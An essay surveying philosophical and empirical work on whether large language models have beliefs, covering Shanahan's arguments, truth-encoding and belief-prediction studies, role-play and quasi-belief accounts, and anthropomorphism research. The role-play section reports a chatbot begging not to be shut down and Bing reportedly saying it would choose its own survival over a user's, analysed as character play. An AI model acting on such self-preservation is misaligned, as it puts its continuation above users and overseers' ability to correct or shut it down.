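Experiments on factual sentences come closer to Shanahan's premise. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reports that sufficiently large language models represent the truth of simple statements linearly, meaning roughly that a flat boundary through the space of internal activity separates true statements from false ones. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) show one way that training on prediction could produce this. They trained a very small network on data in which true statements tend to occur together, as do false ones. In such data,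 recognizing whether the text so far is true makes it easier to predict what comes next. The network first memorized individual facts and then, over a longer period, learned to separate true from false, which reduced its prediction errors. Experiments on full-sized language models supported the same pattern.

Shanahan wrote that the special relationship between propositions and truth "is apparent only to the humans" who ask the questions or supplied the data. These results cast doubt on that but don't settle it. In a note to the 2026 version of their paper, Goldstein and Levinstein say that *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2024) found flaws in two earlier studies that claimed to detect an internal distinction between truth and falsehood. Goldstein and Levinstein have no full answer to whether models mark sentences as true or false and use those marks to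 determine their output.

Shanahan could still reply that even a reliable internal marker follows the truth only as far as the training text does. If every text in the training data put Burundi north of Rwanda, the marker would presumably label "Burundi is north of Rwanda" as true. A person who had read only those texts would make the same mistake, but could discover it by travelling to Rwanda. Shanahan's "whatever they are" was too strong as a claim about what a network can contain, but he was right that a network that has only text can't correct a mistake that all of its text shares.

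### Predicting what a model will do from what it believes

Two studies from 2026 test whether attributing beliefs to a model helps to predict its behaviour, without examining the network's internal workings. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) used three kinds of case: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and social science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. They asked each model 16 questions about every case, with 500 cases of each kind. Some questions asked how likely something was, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

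Smolin and Wilder then tried to account for all 16 answers with a single number *z* between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For decisions where the prompt implies a threshold *t*, one version of their formula is

logit P(yes) = α + β [logit(z) − logit(t)]

Here logit(p) means log(p / (1 − p)), and α and β are numbers fitted to the model's answers. Suppose α is 0 and β is 4 (both values are invented), and the prompt says to test any patient whose chance of disease is above one third. The formula predicts that the model will recommend the test 94% of the time if *z* is 0.5, and 6% of the time if *z* is 0.2.

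They estimated *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models did much worse, and they tended to require a higher probability before saying yes if the prompt described the same decision as a bet. This effect had largely disappeared in the strongest models. For the best models, asking for a probability captured over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

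For an interpretationist, these results are good evidence that the models have beliefs. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all the results and still deny this. Shanahan could also point out that the test measures consistency, so a model could pass it while being wrong about every patient, and that the models had only a written description of each patient.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared what language models choose with the reasons they give. For example, a model had to choose between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and then name the attribute that mattered most. Other versions of the task replaced the drug theme with public policies or software. For each theme, they fitted a simple statistical model to choices on 400 problems and tested it on 100 new ones. They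 did this for four families of fairly small language models, each with and without extended reasoning.

The statistical model predicted 80.4% of the new choices. But the attribute the language model named matched the one that best explained the choice only 61.0% of the time. Some, but not all, of these mismatches were close calls between two attributes. In 314 cases where the two attributes differed, Freedman and Toni removed each in turn from the description. Removing the one their statistical model had identified changed the choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the one the language model had named.

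Freedman and Toni borrow the term "superficial belief" from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who holds that belief depends on stable patterns in outward behaviour. They claim only a weak version of it. Even that may be too strong, because a tendency to put efficacy before safety is more like a preference than a belief about how things are. Their findings don't conflict with Smolin and Wilder's, since a capable model may accurately report the probability it assigns to something while a smaller one may be unreliable in explaining its choices.

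### Climbing the ladder

In the 2024 note, Shanahan says that the paper considers a series of increasingly sophisticated systems, and that it becomes more appropriate to speak of belief further along the series. He uses a pot of water to illustrate what the simplest systems lack. A person who is asked whether the pot is full can walk over, look inside and report back, which a simple dialogue agent can't do, however well it converses. Shanahan thinks that the word "belief" originally belongs to situations like this, where people change what they say and do after finding something out.

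The next system up can consult an outside source such as Wikipedia. In the February 2023 version, Shanahan still resists speaking of belief. He says that when Alice looks up Burundi, the change in her reflects her nature as an animal that uses language and shares a world and an evolutionary history with other people. This is a new requirement, and if shared ancestry were necessary for belief, no machine could ever qualify. The lack of shared ancestry makes more sense as a reason to expect that machines will differ from people in ways the word "belief" tends to hide. Shanahan's milder wording in the journal version rests on something a developer can provide, the ability to look for evidence and change an answer to fit it.

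Shanahan imagines showing a picture of a dog to a model trained on images and text, which replies that the picture shows a dog. The reply may depend on something that often appears with dogs, such as a kennel, in which case the model might also report a dog when there is only a kennel. He concludes that the model's words are merely correlated with the picture, whereas people's words about the world are causally connected to it. That can't be right in general, because the picture does cause the reply. The question is which part of the picture causes it, and one can find out by removing the kennel. Shanahan would be more comfortable with a system that made guesses about an image, checked them and trained itself not to repeat the false ones.

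SayCan, a robot system from 2022, can act on physical objects. If a user asks it to clear up a spill, a language model scores possible actions by how useful they would be, and a separate module uses the robot's sensors to score how feasible each one is. In an invented example, finding a sponge scores 0.6 for usefulness but only 0.1 for feasibility, because no sponge is in sight, while finding a paper towel scores 0.3 and 0.9. Multiplying the scores gives 0.06 for the sponge and 0.27 for the towel, so the robot chooses the towel.

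Shanahan remains cautious because SayCan's language model learned from text alone, not by talking to people while doing things with them, and because the robot uses language for very little. He concludes that people should be "just as cautious" in describing embodied systems as disembodied ones. In the 2024 note, however, he says the need for caution "gradually lessens" as systems gain abilities, and he calls this the arc of the original paper.

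These statements are hard to reconcile. The earlier one may apply only to the robots of the time, which had a handful of simple actions. Even so, a robot that checks whether there is a sponge should get at least as much credit for having beliefs as a chatbot that checks Wikipedia. The position in the note is better because it follows from Shanahan's own argument. If "belief" is misleading because a system can't check what it says, the word should be less misleading for a system that can.

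The note ranks retrieving web pages and running code equally, but they are different kinds of check. A web page is more testimony, whereas a program's output results from something the agent has done. In their 2026 version, Goldstein and Levinstein describe agents that have web browsers, code editors and file systems. These agents divide a goal into parts, write code, run tests and try again when a plan fails. Suppose one of them reports that its program can handle an empty list, runs a test, sees the program crash and corrects both the report and the code. This closely resembles the scene with the pot of water. For claims about that program, the agent can do what Shanahan's first premise requires, and in this respect it ranks above SayCan, whose language model suggests actions without accounting for what the sensors find.

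Goldstein and Levinstein give several reasons for doubt. The agent's goals come from the user, it starts each session with no memory of the last, and its behaviour depends heavily on the wording of its prompts. Where its goals come from matters more for whether it has desires than for whether it has beliefs, and employees also work towards goals that other people set. The lack of memory is a more serious problem, because an agent that discovers a bug won't know about it in the next session unless it has saved a note.

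What the agent can check also depends on the subject. It can run a program, but it can't look into a pot without a camera or a person's help. It would have to rely on what people have written to find out what lies south of Rwanda. Bob probably relies on that too, although he could go and see.

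## Role play and other ways of describing chatbots

Readers who accept Shanahan's advice still need some way to describe what a chatbot does. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that the terms for human behaviour were the best available for this, and that they had no trouble remembering the chatbot was a machine. The complaint is fair, because talk of tokens and parameters does little to explain why a chatbot starts pleading with a user.

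In *Nature* in November 2023, Shanahan and colleagues suggested instead thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. The character can have beliefs, desires and fears, and people can describe these in ordinary words as long as they don't attribute them to the model. As Shanahan acknowledges, the idea draws heavily on "Simulators", a long blog post published in September 2022 under the pseudonym Janus.

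### How a chatbot plays a part

The hidden dialogue prompt describes a role, usually a helpful assistant, and the most likely continuation is what someone in that role would say. The conversation then adds to the description and may override it, so a user can lead the chatbot into a role its developers never intended. The roles come from the novels, screenplays, biographies and interviews in the training text.

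Suppose a user tells a chatbot that it will be shut down, and it begs them not to. Science fiction is full of machines that plead or fight back when threatened, and Shanahan explains the begging as the chatbot playing one of these characters. We can say that the character is afraid and wants to survive, and predict that it will bargain next, without having to say that the model is afraid. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly told a user that, if it had to choose between the user's survival and its own, "I would probably choose my own". Shanahan and colleagues interpret this remark in the same way.

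They admit that the comparison with an actor is imperfect, because an actor studies one part in advance. A chatbot is more like an improviser who hasn't settled on a part. In their more exact version, it keeps many possible characters "in superposition", which means that there is a probability distribution over all the characters who fit the conversation so far. Each reply narrows the distribution. Here is how that might work in the shutdown case, with invented numbers:

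| Character | Probability before | Chance that this character pleads | Product | Probability after a plea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm assistant | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.11 |
| Frightened AI | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.064 | 0.81 |
| Joker | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.006 | 0.08 |

The products add up to 0.079, so the chatbot pleads only about 8% of the time. But once it has pleaded, the plea is part of the text it must continue, and the frightened AI goes from 8% to 81%. A user who then gets ten fearful replies in a row might think they have uncovered a lasting fear, when the first reply was an unlucky draw. (The calculation uses Bayes' rule and is not in the *Nature* paper. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the network represents separate characters at all.)

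They support the idea with the game of 20 questions. A chatbot agrees to think of an object, answers yes-or-no questions about it, and finally names it. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. A person who had thought of a teapot would say "teapot" every time. They note that a chatbot could avoid this by writing the object down in a hidden monologue. A system that keeps such notes from turn to turn can commit to an object or a plan, so superposition describes it less well.

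Role play is most useful for telling apart different kinds of false statement. A chatbot that is making things up will give very different answers when the user regenerates its reply. A chatbot whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may say every time that France are the champions, as an honest and well-informed person would have said in 2018. A chatbot playing a crooked car dealer may also give consistent answers to any one buyer, but it will lie about the car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. An investigator can expose it by posing as both buyers. These tests separate invention, honest error and deceit without settling whether the model itself believes anything.

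Shanahan and colleagues developed the role-play account for base models, and they say it is unclear how well it applies after fine-tuning, which may blur the line between the simulator and its characters. This is a serious limitation, since developers fine-tune commercial chatbots to have a particular personality. If a chatbot plays the same character in nearly every conversation, it is less useful to distinguish the character's habits from the system's. Describing an agent's behavior as role play is also no reason to worry less about it. Shanahan and colleagues write that when an agent can send email or move money, the difference between playing a character who acts for itself and really acting for itself begins to look "a little moot".

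### Can something without a mind play a part?

Shanahan defended the proposal at an October 2024 colloquium of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, which Storrs-Fox summarizes in *How To Think About Large Language Models*. The computer scientist Rahul Santhanam agreed that people should be careful about attributing beliefs to these systems, but objected that playing a role might require beliefs and intentions. An actor playing Hamlet knows that he isn't Hamlet and intends the audience to see a prince. If a chatbot can't have beliefs and intentions, perhaps it can't play a role either.

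Cappelen and Dever make the same objection more sharply in a footnote. They argue that anyone who won't say that the chatbot Claude believes Madrid is the capital of Spain must instead say that it plans to play a question-answerer and believes that naming Madrid is a good way to do so. This attributes more and odder mental states to Claude than the ordinary description does.

Storrs-Fox doesn't report a reply from Shanahan, but the *Nature* paper suggests one. It calls role play a metaphor and also describes the model as a simulator with no beliefs or goals of its own. A flight simulator produces turbulence without planning to, so the objection applies to "play a role", taken literally, but not to "simulate". However, "simulate" is less helpful to ordinary users, who know much more about actors than about simulators.

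Santhanam also asked where playing something ends and doing it begins. A chess computer really does play chess, he said, and may even know the best move. This objection is harder to answer, because a simulated chess player can win a real game, even though a simulated storm leaves everyone dry. Whether believing is more like the storm or the chess game is unclear, and the answer may differ from one mental word to another. A chatbot that plays a character adding up a bill correctly has added up the bill, but a simulated fear might be nothing like fear. Shanahan and colleagues treat all these words alike when they write that it is "role-play all the way down".

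The philosopher Anita Avramides challenged Shanahan from the opposite side, asking what exactly chatbots lack when he says they don't participate in our world. Without an answer, nobody can judge whether a later system has acquired it. She also warned against "sell[ing] our words cheap" by applying them to systems that are merely good enough. She is partly concerned with what is valuable in human activities, so her concern would remain even if no user were misled. If "advise" comes to cover any useful output, for instance, the word may no longer imply that the adviser cares how things turn out.

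### Whether people mean what they say

Cappelen and Dever argue that people who say a chatbot "told" them something are not just speaking loosely or playing along. If they were, nobody would need a new vocabulary.

People who speak loosely usually back down when questioned. A man who says his refrigerator is angry will, if asked whether refrigerators can be angry, explain that the ice machine keeps turning off. But a woman who says ChatGPT told her how to get from Heathrow to central London will stand by it and add that it gave several routes. Speakers can also adjust how loosely they are talking, as in "dinner will be ready in roughly an hour". But "Claude roughly answered my question" can only mean that the answer was a bit off the point, not that Claude did something a bit like answering. One can also say that Simon and ChatGPT both answered, using the same verb for both, and that verb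 applies literally to Simon.

On the pretence view, talking to a chatbot is like a children's tea party in which leaves serve as cups and pouring water onto a leaf counts as filling a cup. The chatbot's text would be the prop, and the user would pretend that it says something. Cappelen and Dever reply that people know when they are pretending, get tired of it and stop. People can also change the rules of a pretence, so that a broom that was a horse becomes a dragon, but no chatbot user decides that "Madrid is the capital of Spain" will now count as a question about Hitchcock films.

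These are good arguments about what users are doing, but they don't show that the users are right. Shanahan worried that people no longer treat such talk as shorthand, and a woman who insists that ChatGPT really told her the way is taking it literally. The examples are also mostly of answering, telling and finding errors, which are close to tasks. Someone who says "ChatGPT thinks I live in Leeds" might more readily admit to speaking loosely. As Cappelen and Dever recognize, the arguments against pretence don't apply to role play either, because Shanahan attributes the pretending to the chatbot, not the user.

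### Many beliefs and one desire

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, credits chatbots with more than Shanahan does in one respect and less in another. He adopts Dennett's generous test, under which a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it successfully predicts its behavior, and asks which beliefs and desires a chatbot would then have.

Frankish asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac got married, and it named Berdychiv in Ukraine. He then asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, where the bride was, and where a fan called Sally should go to see the town where he married. The replies all fitted Berdychiv. Frankish thinks nobody could have predicted them without crediting ChatGPT with a belief about where the wedding took place. By the same reasoning, it has millions of other beliefs. In another trial it said Paris, and he grants that some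 of its output can't be interpreted this way.

Desires are different because, on Dennett's approach, they depend on a system's needs, and Frankish argues that a language model has no needs. It gains nothing by informing or comforting anyone. A chess computer doesn't play for fun or glory either, so the simplest description is that it wants to play chess. Likewise, he says, a chatbot wants only to play "the chat game", whose rule is to produce replies that are cooperative by human standards, meaning informative, truthful, relevant and clear. On this view, the chatbot is making moves in the game, not advising or warning anybody.

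One could say the same of people if their words were all we had to go on. Frankish replies that human talk is part of a much larger pattern of behaviour, which only a richer set of desires can explain. By that reasoning, his conclusion may not hold for newer systems. A coding agent that keeps going until its tests pass also has a larger pattern of behaviour, though a small one compared with a person's, and "it wants the tests to pass" predicts what it will do next better than "it wants to chat".

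The chat game also helps with Santhanam's first objection. If a chess computer can play chess without enjoying it, a chatbot might play a part while having only a disposition to make suitable moves. Frankish would then be describing the player and Shanahan the part. They would still disagree about belief, because Frankish attributes the belief about Berdychiv to ChatGPT itself.

### Quasi-beliefs

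The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, proposes new terms that avoid this disagreement. A system has a "quasi-belief" that something is true if we can interpret its behaviour as that of someone who believes it, and "quasi-desire" works the same way. Unlike Dennett, Chalmers leaves open whether a system with quasi-beliefs has real beliefs.

Chalmers knows that this commits him to little, as passages quoted in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) show. He says that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, and that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the shape of the flat. Congdon objects that the term therefore can't distinguish a modern chatbot from ELIZA, the simple chatbot of the 1960s, and that an instruction to play a villain can reverse a chatbot's quasi-beliefs at once. Congdon prefers to say that these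 systems "predict" and "steer".

The first objection holds the word to too high a standard. A zoologist can say that a flea and a horse both jump, and then measure how far. The second objection is better, but someone who describes chatbots as role-playing can answer that the character has changed, an answer Chalmers's terms alone don't supply. Other critics complain that the single prefix "quasi-" hides how unevenly chatbots resemble people, closely in one task and hardly at all in the next. The prefix does mark a difference, but the speaker still has to say what it is.

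Chalmers also asks what has the quasi-beliefs, and settles on the "thread", a series of processing steps, each of which receives the history of the conversation from the one before. As Congdon reports the argument, the model can't have them because it does nothing by itself. A particular computer can't either, because providers serve many users on one machine and move conversations between machines. Even changing the model halfway through doesn't seem to end the conversation. Shanahan and colleagues had listed similar candidates when they asked what a chatbot playing a frightened AI would try to save: the servers, the process running for all users, or only the instance in this conversation.

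*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, an online essay, explains Chalmers's comparison of a thread to an Amazon shopping cart, which also runs on several machines around the world. It calls such things virtual, not fictional. Unlike Frodo, who can't respond to a reader, a chatbot takes in what the user types and answers it, however insubstantial a thread may seem.

*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) combines the thread with the character. On the view it presents as realism, characters exist, have beliefs and desires, and are continuous over time because their earlier states cause later ones. The character emerges in the conversation, and a user and one or more models sustain it together. The paper's minimal claim is that characters make sense as minded beings, so it may be useful to treat them as if they had beliefs and desires that persist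 through a conversation.

Human-like description is useful because it can help users predict what a chatbot will say. If a character has said that it distrusts doctors, a user can guess what it will say about a prescription. But that guess only applies to this character in this conversation. A company can't use it to predict how the same model will treat the next thousand customers, which it often needs to know before releasing the model.

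### Does the wording change what people think?

Shanahan's advice assumes that words such as "knows" affect how people treat machines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews research relevant to this assumption.

In a preregistered study, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming found that people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge, memory and reasoning were also more likely to take its advice. Those who credited it with more emotion were slightly less likely to take its advice, and those who credited it with more consciousness were no more likely to. If this pattern is general, saying that a chatbot "knows" things carries more risk of encouraging too much trust than saying that it "feels" things. But the study doesn't show which came first, and people may credit ChatGPT with knowledge because it has given them good advice.

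Shaw and Nave ran three preregistered experiments with 1,372 participants, who could consult an AI assistant while solving puzzles adapted from a standard test of reflective thinking. The researchers varied whether the assistant was right. Good advice raised people's scores, and bad advice lowered them below the scores of people with no assistant. Consulting the assistant also made people more confident, even when its advice was wrong. The results show that misplaced trust can make people's answers much worse, but the experiments didn't test whether human-like wording produces that trust.

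Petersen and Almor found that describing an AI system as an agent rather than an instrument changed how people divided responsibility for harm between the system and its creators, which would be relevant to a court.

There is little evidence about researchers' own wording, which is Shanahan's particular concern. Using an automated measure, Ibrahim and Cheng found that human-like phrasing is becoming more common in the abstracts of computer science papers. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that calling a model's intermediate text its "reasoning" has led even experts to overestimate the model, and they prefer "intermediate computations". But the trend in abstracts doesn't show that the phrasing affects readers, and experts may overestimate a model because of its results. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would give readers two versions of one paper, differing only in such words,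 and ask what they thought the system could do.

Freire and colleagues nevertheless recommend rewriting "ChatGPT performs at a human level on this benchmark" to say that the researchers observe its outputs reaching a score similar to that of humans. The change seems hardly worth the extra words, because people also say that engines and shares "perform" without thinking they have minds. "Human level" is more likely to mislead, and the new sentence keeps that comparison.

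### New words and altered ones

Shanahan wrote at the end of the original paper that living with these "exotic mind-like" things might change what people mean by "believes" and "thinks", or lead them to coin new terms, and that either would take time. New terms have begun to appear. Besides "quasi-belief", Freire and colleagues mention "instrumental knowledge", Yildirim and Paul's term for statistical connections that allow useful predictions without a human grasp of concepts. Several writers also want to replace "hallucination" as the word for a chatbot's false statements, because it suggests that the system perceives things. They have proposed "mirage", "confabulation" and "bullshit", among others. But "mirage" suggests that the user is misperceiving something, and "bullshit" implies a speaker who doesn't care about the truth.

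Capraro (2026), in *LLMorphism*, suggests that people may also start to describe human thought in terms used for language models, such as prompting, pattern completion and next-token prediction, and so come to think of themselves as language models. He offers this as a hypothesis and says there is no direct evidence yet of how common it is or what effects it has. If this happened, "believes" would come closer to meaning the same thing for a person as for a chatbot, without any change in chatbots.

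In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), Shanahan considers a possible shift in usage and asks whether mimicry can gradually become the real thing. He takes the most contested word, "consciousness", and asks whether anything would be lost if everyone came to use it as though good enough mimicry eventually counted. His overview of the essay leaves the question open and suggests that people might avoid the dilemma by finding new ways to talk about entities with "consciousness-like" attributes. In a later essay on disembodied minds, he draws on Wittgenstein, Jacques Derrida and the Buddhist philosopher Nāgārjuna to ask what time and selfhood could be for something like a chatbot, and finds that existing vocabulary can barely express even a metaphorical answer.
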